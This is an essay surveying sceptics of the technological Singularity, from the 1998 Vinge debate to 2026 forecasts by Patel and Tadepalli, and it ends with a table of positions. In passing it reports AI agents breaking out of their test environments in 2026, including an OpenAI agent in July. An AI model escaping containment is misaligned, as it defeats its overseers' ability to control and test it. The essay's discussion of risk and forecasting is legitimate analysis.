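### Closing the question from the other side

Singularitarians can reply that they started a debate that hardly anyone else wanted to have. MIRI now calls for an international "off switch" that would let governments halt the development of superintelligence. The head of the United Nations responded to the 2023 statement on extinction within a fortnight. Nobody would have proposed the Sanders and Casar bill, which would ban AI that exceeds human cognition, if everyone thought superintelligence was a fantasy. The bill would have Congress decide whether to allow such AI, the question that talk of inevitability is supposed to have removed from debate.

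This is a good defence of the Singularity hypothesis, but it does not support the claim that the Singularity is inevitable. A campaign to halt superintelligence makes sense only if a halt might work. Vinge discussed safety while arguing that nobody could prevent the Singularity. Belief in inevitability therefore does not end all discussion of risk, but it limits that discussion to how to make the event go well.

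Critics can also close a discussion, most easily by ridicule. Treder mentions that people were already calling the Singularity the "Rapture of the Nerds" in 2009, and regrets that such jokes drew attention away from the benefits of thinking about the future. In a passage quoted by Fisher and Severini, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed in 2007 that the vast majority of AI researchers in universities and industry "remain deeply skeptical" of Kurzweil's kind of optimism. Their scepticism was legitimate, but according to Fisher and Severini, many academics would not discuss the subject at all. People outside universities therefore carried on the debate in their own vocabulary and without academic criticism. Fisher and Severini hold universities partly responsible for the weaknesses that academics now complain about.

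Refusing to look far ahead can also narrow the debate. Acemoglu's ten-year limit is sensible for an economist who wants reliable figures, but if every respectable scholar kept to it, only enthusiasts would think about dangers that take twenty years to develop. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy circles often dismissed human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while scientists at the leading companies were seriously pursuing it.

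Some critics are as certain that superhuman AI will fail as Kurzweil is that it will succeed. Leach writes that AI "will never live up to" the promises companies make for it. Davis compared futurists who postpone their dates to Harold Camping, an American preacher who predicted the world would end in May 2011 and then moved the date to October. If superhuman AI is bound to fail, there is again no need to decide whether anyone should build it. After the advances of 2026, that certainty is harder to defend than when Davis wrote in 2021.

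In boyd's view, both sides can gain from sounding certain. Investors like to hear that a product will definitely change the world, and critics who predict definite disaster write better opinion pieces and attract more funding. In their study of NASA, Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi found that certainty can also be useful, because talking about a future mission as settled helped scientists work together and cope with unreliable budgets. But politicians can refuse to fund NASA, and boyd sees fewer such checks on AI companies.

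Instead, boyd recommends thinking in probabilities, as a good doctor does. The doctor explains how chemotherapy changes a patient's chances, without promising that it will work, then adjusts the treatment as results come in. Governments could ask how a new law or a new model changes the chances of different futures, and set up ways to check. At present, boyd complains, people predict that AI will disrupt whole industries, but hardly anyone is building ways to find out whether it does.

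Hughes made a similarly practical suggestion in 2009. He thought Singularitarians were too parochial because they assumed that superhuman AI would come from a designer's laboratory and then improve itself out of control. He said it might also emerge unplanned on the internet, and that Singularitarians should talk to people in neighbouring fields, "first and most importantly" in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity specialists know how to investigate problems like the escape of an OpenAI agent from its test environment in July 2026.

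## What do sceptics who accept the hypothesis believe?

Many people who take the Singularity seriously deny that it has to happen, for different reasons. Some doubt that anyone will learn to write the software. Others expect superhuman machines but think the rest of the world would slow their effects. Some want governments and companies to stop building such machines.

### The exchange of 1998

Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the Singularity in the 1990s ranged so widely that nobody examined one claim for long. So in 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' mailing list. I. J. Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were among those who were invited but did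 not comment.

Yudkowsky told the group that nobody could avoid the Singularity, but most of the others were more cautious. Damien Sullivan granted that beings who think a thousand times faster than people might one day swamp humanity, but wrote, "I don't believe it is inevitable, or entirely likely." The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected breakdowns and power failures to act like friction, which keeps real curves from reaching infinity. David Brin, another novelist, thought a Singularity highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction were spreading faster than wisdom, which is a reason to hope for a Singularity but doesn't make one more likely.

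Bostrom complained that people were using one word for three separate claims:

- Verticality: at some point, technology will develop extremely fast.
- Superintelligence: someone will create minds superior to human ones.
- Unpredictability: beyond some point, nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Bostrom thought Vinge believed all three, but pointed out that one could be true without the others. For example, engineers might learn to build almost anything molecule by molecule before they had superintelligence. Progress would then be very fast, but people would still need several years to design most of what they wanted to build, so Bostrom would not call it a Singularity.

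The odds a person gives a Singularity can therefore depend heavily on the definition. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 90% chance, verticality a 60% chance if superintelligence arrives, and unpredictability a 30% chance if both happen. That person should give a Singularity a 90% chance if the word means superintelligence alone, but only about 16% if it means all three.

Bostrom doubted unpredictability most. He reasoned that people would choose the first superintelligence's values, and that it would then rearrange the world to suit them. Anyone who could guess those values could roughly predict the result, even if the superintelligence wanted only to turn the universe into park benches. Hal Finney, a programmer on the mailing list, added that a butterfly cannot understand people but survives by avoiding large animals, which is a kind of successful prediction. Bostrom's argument assumes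 that the designers make no serious mistake. In 2026 the leading companies still say they don't know how to guarantee that, so guessing the designers' values may not be enough.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum computing physicist, assumed for the sake of argument that people would build machines smarter than themselves within a few decades. He thought Vinge's conclusion still required three hypotheses. The "Dominant AI Hypothesis" is that machines will take over every area where people care about being in charge. The "Incomprehensibility Hypothesis" is that nobody can predict what happens after that. The "Defeatist Hypothesis" is that technology will then make everything possible that physics allows, so there is no point in predicting anything.

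Nielsen found the hypothesis of dominance highly questionable. The physicist Richard Feynman was extremely intelligent but never ran for president. People and bacteria can both claim to be the dominant species on Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things, and superintelligent machines might likewise occupy a niche that nobody else wants. This seems less likely now than it did in 1998, because today's AI companies compete with other industries for electricity and sell systems that do the same work as people. Nielsen worked on AI himself from 2011 to 2015 but later began to doubt that this was wise, because he feared it might end in catastrophe.

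His case against the other two hypotheses has held up better. People can predict something without being certain by judging some outcomes more likely than others, as most did before Bill Clinton beat Bob Dole in 1996. They can also discover limits on what future machines can do without knowing how those machines will work. In 1982 physicists used only facts known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, a limit that would apply even to a superintelligence.

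Sandberg asked what a technology would need to give its first owner power over everyone else. It would have to be impossible to resist, even by hiding. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to stop others from developing anything similar, able to detect their attempts, and willing to use the technology even if desperate opponents struck back. The United States built the first atomic bomb but could not stop other countries from building their own. Sandberg thought superintelligence was unlikely to meet these conditions either, because its developers would have rivals working on early versions too.

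### "A Surge, not a Singularity"

Max More, the founder of the Extropians, had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI. But he questioned whether superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and whether it would transform the world within weeks.

More doubted that human-level AI would quickly lead to superintelligence. He pointed out that human-level minds already exist, yet human scientists had not found a way to make people much more intelligent. He saw no reason why a machine of similar ability should do better. A faster machine would still have a limited imagination and would have to wait for the results of experiments. He thought that a few such machines would make little difference, and that millions working together would bring impressively fast progress but no sudden break. Getting from human-level AI to something far greater might take years,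 decades or even centuries.

He then argued that even a true superintelligence would need money and would depend on companies, officials and other machines that work at their own pace. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with two years spent on scientists' thinking and eight on trials and approvals. A machine that did all the thinking in a second would still need eight years. More's historical example was the computer. Businesses used computers for decades before their productivity visibly rose, because they first had to reorganise their work around them. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity."

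More's account probably describes hospitals and government offices well, but it is less convincing for AI companies. They can run most of their experiments on computers, and they use their own products, so they don't have to persuade a cautious customer to adopt them. Patel reports that among OpenAI researchers who use AI, the heaviest-spending tenth went from spending about $1,000 a day on coding agents at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. A company could therefore develop superintelligence quickly while the rest of the economy was still learning to use the previous year's models.

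Part of the disagreement is about words. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion allows decades for the step from superhuman AI to something far beyond it, so he could accept much of More's timetable.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge answered that he was making only two claims. The first was that creating superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that such intelligence would lead to progress that people find harder to understand than past advances. He added that neither claim covers what the world would be like afterwards.

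This claim was far weaker than the one in Vinge's 1993 essay, which called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and technology's possibilities. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle"), complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. He had wanted Vinge to defend his views on how soon and how fast this would happen, but Vinge had left those views out of the definition. The narrower claim is easier to defend only because it leaves out the disputed parts.

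By 1998 Vinge, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, had ranked possible outcomes, after joking that it was foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a very sudden Singularity arising from huge numbers of small networked devices. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

### Vinge's futures without a Singularity

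Vinge developed this doubt in two later talks. In notes for a conference, Vinge (2005) called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" and suggested a gloomy law under which software effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power. A millionfold improvement in hardware, from a million units to a trillion, would then only double the software's effectiveness, because the base-10 logarithm would rise from 6 to 12.

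In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future". This claim can be true even if the Singularity probably won't happen. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the chances were 40% for a catastrophe, 25% for a Singularity, and 20% and 15% for two other non-catastrophic futures, the Singularity would be the most likely non-catastrophic outcome but would have a 75% chance of not happening.

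Vinge called a future in which the Singularity fails to arrive the "Age of Failed Dreams", and imagined elderly nerds in care homes in 2040 asking where it was. He also described signs that it was failing. Programmers would still be writing software by hand. Projects meant to exploit powerful new hardware would collapse so completely that no amount of money could hide the failure, especially projects to fully automate systems such as air traffic control. Customers would then stop buying better chips that nobody could use properly, and manufacturers would slow down, so Moore's law would fail even without a physical barrier. Materials research would stagnate for lack of better computers, and strong AI would never arrive.

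Most of these symptoms have not appeared by December 2026:

- **Programming by hand.** Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.
- **Collapsing projects.** The most alarming failures of 2026 were agents that broke out of their test environments. Vinge had expected software to do too little, but these agents did more than their makers wanted.
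- **Falling demand for chips.** Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis and is not related to Dwarkesh Patel, said that AI infrastructure accounted for most of America's economic growth in 2025. The share may be lower, since imported chips do not count towards growth, but demand is clearly not falling.
- **A slowdown without a physical barrier.** The number of transistors per chip has been growing more slowly than Moore's law predicts, but mainly because smaller transistors are so hard and expensive to make.
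- **No strong AI.** This one is still open. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but cannot do the job of his video editor.

Vinge's logarithmic law may have been partly right, since Thorstad also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing brings only steady gains in performance. But companies have increased their computing power so quickly that these steady gains have made AI very useful. If investors stopped paying for that growth, Vinge's symptoms could still appear before 2040.

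Vinge also described three futures without a Singularity. In "A Return to MADness", countries again threaten each other with huge nuclear arsenals, under the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and environmental stress makes war more likely. In "The Golden Age", population falls peacefully, everyone becomes well off, and people have thousands of years to catch up on the discoveries they missed. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters repeatedly bring down civilisation, and it recovers each time. Vinge found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age. He considered nuclear war so dangerous that avoiding it should come first in any long-term planning, whether or not a Singularity was coming.

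### Turning a prophecy into a hypothesis

Vinge's symptoms gave people a way to test his forecast, and scholars later tried to make the wider debate more testable. The philosophers and computer scientists Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which grew out of conference sessions in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. Eden recalls that nobody at those sessions argued for ignoring the risks of AI, but that critics and supporters had not yet properly debated each other. The editors therefore invited essays from experts with opposing views and printed a short rebuttal from a known critic after each one.

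One of the contributors, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, accepted accelerating change and superintelligence but rejected a break in history. He measured complexity by the energy flowing through each kilogram of a thing every second, which is about 0.0002 joules for the Sun and more than one for a human body. Chaisson saw this quantity rising from stars to living things to machines, and saw no reason to consider superintelligence "any more important than the past emergence of increasingly intricate complex systems". He may be right on a cosmic scale, but that would be little comfort to people, since the evolution of humans was also just one more step in the growth of complexity and was a disaster for many other species.

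Looking back on the project in 2016, Eden wrote that many critics were attacking the plots of films, in which malevolent robots rise up, while researchers were worried that machines might harm people out of mere indifference, just as people hunted the sea mink to extinction without hating it. He also found that nobody had a good way to measure the intelligence of different systems, so it was hard to say how quickly AI was improving. He concluded that the debate had "barely begun". But he doubted that a ban on superintelligence would work, because it would probably push the research underground. So someone can treat the Singularity as a hypothesis and still accept much of Vinge's argument about competition.

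Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, took a similar approach in his introductory book *The Technological Singularity* (2015), exploring a range of scenarios instead of making predictions. He thought human-level AI was possible in principle but difficult to achieve, and that superintelligence could follow it very quickly. For instance, if engineers copied a human brain in software, they could run the copy faster or make many copies. Shanahan disagreed with More, who had no doubt that people would reach human-level AI but expected the step beyond it to be slow.

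In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam said he was completely convinced that smarter-than-human machines were possible, but thought they were "tremendously harder and further away" than enthusiasts believed. He argued that most AI research at the time had nothing to do with general reasoning, and that nobody knew how to upload a brain. He also argued that companies were, in a sense, superhuman intelligences that tried to improve themselves, yet none had pulled far ahead of everyone else.

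Dvorsky replied that even without general reasoning, many very capable specialised systems could do enormous damage if they worked too fast for people to control. Naam answered that the same technology often helps the defenders. Cheap gene sequencing might help a terrorist design a virus, but it also helps doctors identify a new one quickly. The two agreed that people should stop using the word "Singularity", because it suggests infinity and encourages almost religious thinking.

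Naam's point about general reasoning is out of date, since the leading AI companies now build general-purpose systems. His comparison with companies is also weak, because an AI developer can run a thousand copies of its best model, which a company cannot do with its best engineer. But no one has refuted his main claim, that being somewhat smarter than people does not make a machine able to improve itself without limit.

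### A Singularitarian against determinism

The futurist David Wood, who has the word "singularitarian" on his business card, explains what he means by it in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*. He thinks that general AI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, and would be very hard to control. He says that nobody can name a date by which it must arrive, or a date before which it cannot. As an example of how badly experts can misjudge technology, he cites the physicist Lord Kelvin, who declared in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful, seven years before Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. The example is a good warning against saying "never", but Wood could also have cited technologies, such as fusion power, that have taken far longer than experts expected.

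In Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow*, Wood criticises his own side for several bad habits, including "timescale determinism", which is giving a high probability to a narrow range of dates, such as the years around 2045. People who do this usually extend a trend in hardware, and so overlook software. They also forget that a war, a pandemic or an economic collapse could set research back. Wood instead gave general AI about a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and about 50% by 2050, which leaves 50% for later or never.

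Wood uses "outcome determinism" to mean certainty that the result will be wonderful or that it will be terrible. Optimists often assume that a very intelligent machine would also be very ethical. Wood replies that intelligent people are not always good, that a machine's ethics might differ from ours, and that its makers might build it badly. He complains that both kinds of determinism discourage people from trying to influence what happens.

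The Singularity could be inevitable even if its date and outcome are uncertain. A geologist can be certain that a volcano will erupt without knowing when, and Vinge thought in 1993 that people could not prevent the Singularity but could affect how it went. Wood's stronger reason for denying inevitability is that he thinks people could stop. *2026 in memes* (Wood, 2026) calls for a global pause on developing new frontier models, which Wood considers the only reliable route to a good future. His forecast has become much more urgent, and he now expects humanity to reach a turning point around 2029 or perhaps sooner, but he has not concluded that it is too late to choose.

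### Two changes of mind in November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel has shifted his position more than most. In June 2025, he blamed the slow spread of AI in large companies on the models (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small tools for his podcast with them, and found it hard to get humanlike work out of them, partly because they did not keep learning on the job. That December he was still "moderately bearish in the short term" (Patel, 2025, in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*). He reasoned that if companies were close to a machine that learned as people do, they would not need to train so many separate skills into their models.

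By November 2026, when Patel brought his forecast forward to 2030, he no longer thought that AI needed this kind of learning before it could automate AI research. AI's progress in mathematics persuaded him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by October 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel answered that AI had solved the problem without being able to do either.

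He thinks this kind of ability matters even more in AI research, because companies care whether a method works, not whether it is profound. A researcher he knows argues that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier. A machine that kept trying combinations of known ideas might find many such missed opportunities.

Cindy Wu, one of his readers, objected that deciding what to measure is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how quickly a model learns a video game it has never seen. He also suggested training a model only on texts written before 1700 and testing whether it could work out general relativity. The game is a useful test, but the relativity test would give researchers little guidance, because if every model failed, nobody could tell which were getting closer.

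Karthik Tadepalli moved in the opposite direction in the same month, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). He had at first largely endorsed METR's finding that AI had helped Anthropic to double its rate of progress, but then he noticed what some of the figures implied. Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculated that even if the true figure were 7, the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep using the latest models instead of an older one. Tadepalli calculated that this implies AI makes them only about 1.3 times faster.

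The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI's researchers would still have had the older model. Tadepalli accepts that the true effect is probably larger than the survey implies. But he also thinks Anthropic gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, this alone could have made progress 1.24 times as fast. Multiplied by the roughly 1.1-fold gain he derives from OpenAI's survey, this gives about 1.4, which is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 but well below its central estimate of 2.

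Tadepalli's most important objection is that METR measured progress only in AI research. A machine could be the world's best AI researcher and still lack the data it needs to become the best surgeon or diplomat. Patel expects general ability to follow within about a year of automated AI research, while Tadepalli thinks METR's results don't show whether it will. Neither claims that superintelligence is impossible or certain.

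### People who reject the framing

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether "superintelligence" is a useful idea, so they do not belong with these sceptics. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools under human control. They reject technological determinism, especially the idea that AI will decide its own future. They think people should worry less about how intelligent a system is and more about how much power its users give it.

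Like More, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to spread slowly. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. But while More thought that a superintelligence would arrive and have to work within slow institutions, they doubt that any machine will greatly outperform skilled people at tasks such as persuasion or predicting world events. They would therefore rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than try to prevent superintelligence.

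The mathematical results of 2026 show that machines can far outperform people in at least one demanding field. They do not refute the claim about persuasion and forecasting, where luck and missing information may limit machines as well as people. They also give little evidence of how fast hospitals or courts will adopt AI.

In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, Wood suggests that people who call AI "just like any other technology" are often trying to escape their fear of death or of human extinction. Some may be, but their motives don't show whether they are wrong.

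### Where they disagree

The table compares the main positions. Few of these people have said exactly what would change their minds, so most entries in the last column are inferences from their arguments.

| Who | Accepts | Doubts | What would change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | Superintelligence, and perhaps very fast progress | That nobody can predict what follows | Careful predictions about superintelligence that nearly all fail |
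| Nielsen (1998) | Smarter-than-human machines, at least for argument's sake | That they would dominate everything people care about | Machines taking control in one such area after another |
| More (1998) | Human-level AI | A sudden transformation of the world | A superintelligence that remakes the economy within weeks |
| Vinge (2007) | The Singularity as the likeliest outcome without a catastrophe | That people will learn to write the software | More failed projects and falling demand for chips would make him doubt it further |
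| Chaisson (2012) | Acceleration and superintelligence | A unique break in history | A jump that does not fit the long rise in complexity |
| Shanahan (2015) | A possibly rapid step from human-level AI to superintelligence | That anyone can confidently predict one scenario | Evidence that rules out most of the other scenarios |
| Naam | Superhuman machines in principle | That they are near, or would improve without limit | Machines whose improvements keep getting easier |
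| Wood | General AI, possibly soon | Fixed dates and fixed outcomes | Proof that no machine can match the human mind |
| Patel (2026) | Superintelligence by 2030 | That current models can already do most jobs | Automated AI research that produces no general ability |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Some acceleration of AI research by AI | Superintelligence in 2027 | Similar acceleration without extra computing power, and in other fields |
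| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | AI as important as electricity | That superintelligence is a useful concept | Machines that far outperform experts at most tasks and escape human control |

### Are they only hedging?

A critic could fairly accuse sceptics who say only that a Singularity "may" happen of protecting their reputations, because no event could prove them wrong. The charge is less fair against Wood, whose estimate of a 10% chance by 2030 will count for or against his record as a forecaster. Vinge did even better by describing the symptoms of failure in advance.

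A better test is whether sceptics act differently from people who think the Singularity is certain. Vinge did. In his talk, he recommended research into extending life, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years would care more about the distant future. He also recommended settlements beyond Earth, so that one disaster could not kill everyone. He wanted governments to make launches at least ten times cheaper before starting any large programme of human spaceflight. He thought space settlement would probably matter after a Singularity too, but nobody could usefully plan for that world, so planning more than fifty years ahead makes much more sense if there may be no Singularity.

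Suppose that a long-term project costs 1 and is worth 10 if there is no Singularity, but nothing if there is. If *p* is the chance of a Singularity, the project's expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 1, which is positive whenever *p* is below 90%. Someone who puts *p* at 60% should fund the project, but someone who puts it at 95% should not, and neither should someone who is certain. On this decision, a sceptic who thinks a Singularity is very likely therefore acts just like a believer in inevitability. If the project were worth 100, the threshold would rise to 99%, and the person at 95% should fund it.

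Sceptics also have a reason to try to prevent the Singularity. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He wants companies to pause research into better frontier algorithms until they have improved security and alignment. His forecast is more alarming than those of many people who call the Singularity inevitable, but he treats it as a reason to change course. Someone who believes the Singularity is inevitable could support a pause to gain time, but would have no reason to campaign for a permanent ban.

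The two sides should sometimes prepare in the same way. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is before 2029, but Patel reports that they agree the world needs a serious plan either way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that a plan should allow for superintelligence arriving in 2027 and still work if it takes longer. Someone who was certain of the date would need to plan only for that date. Preparing for both possibilities takes more work, and people who are merely protecting their reputations have no reason to do it.
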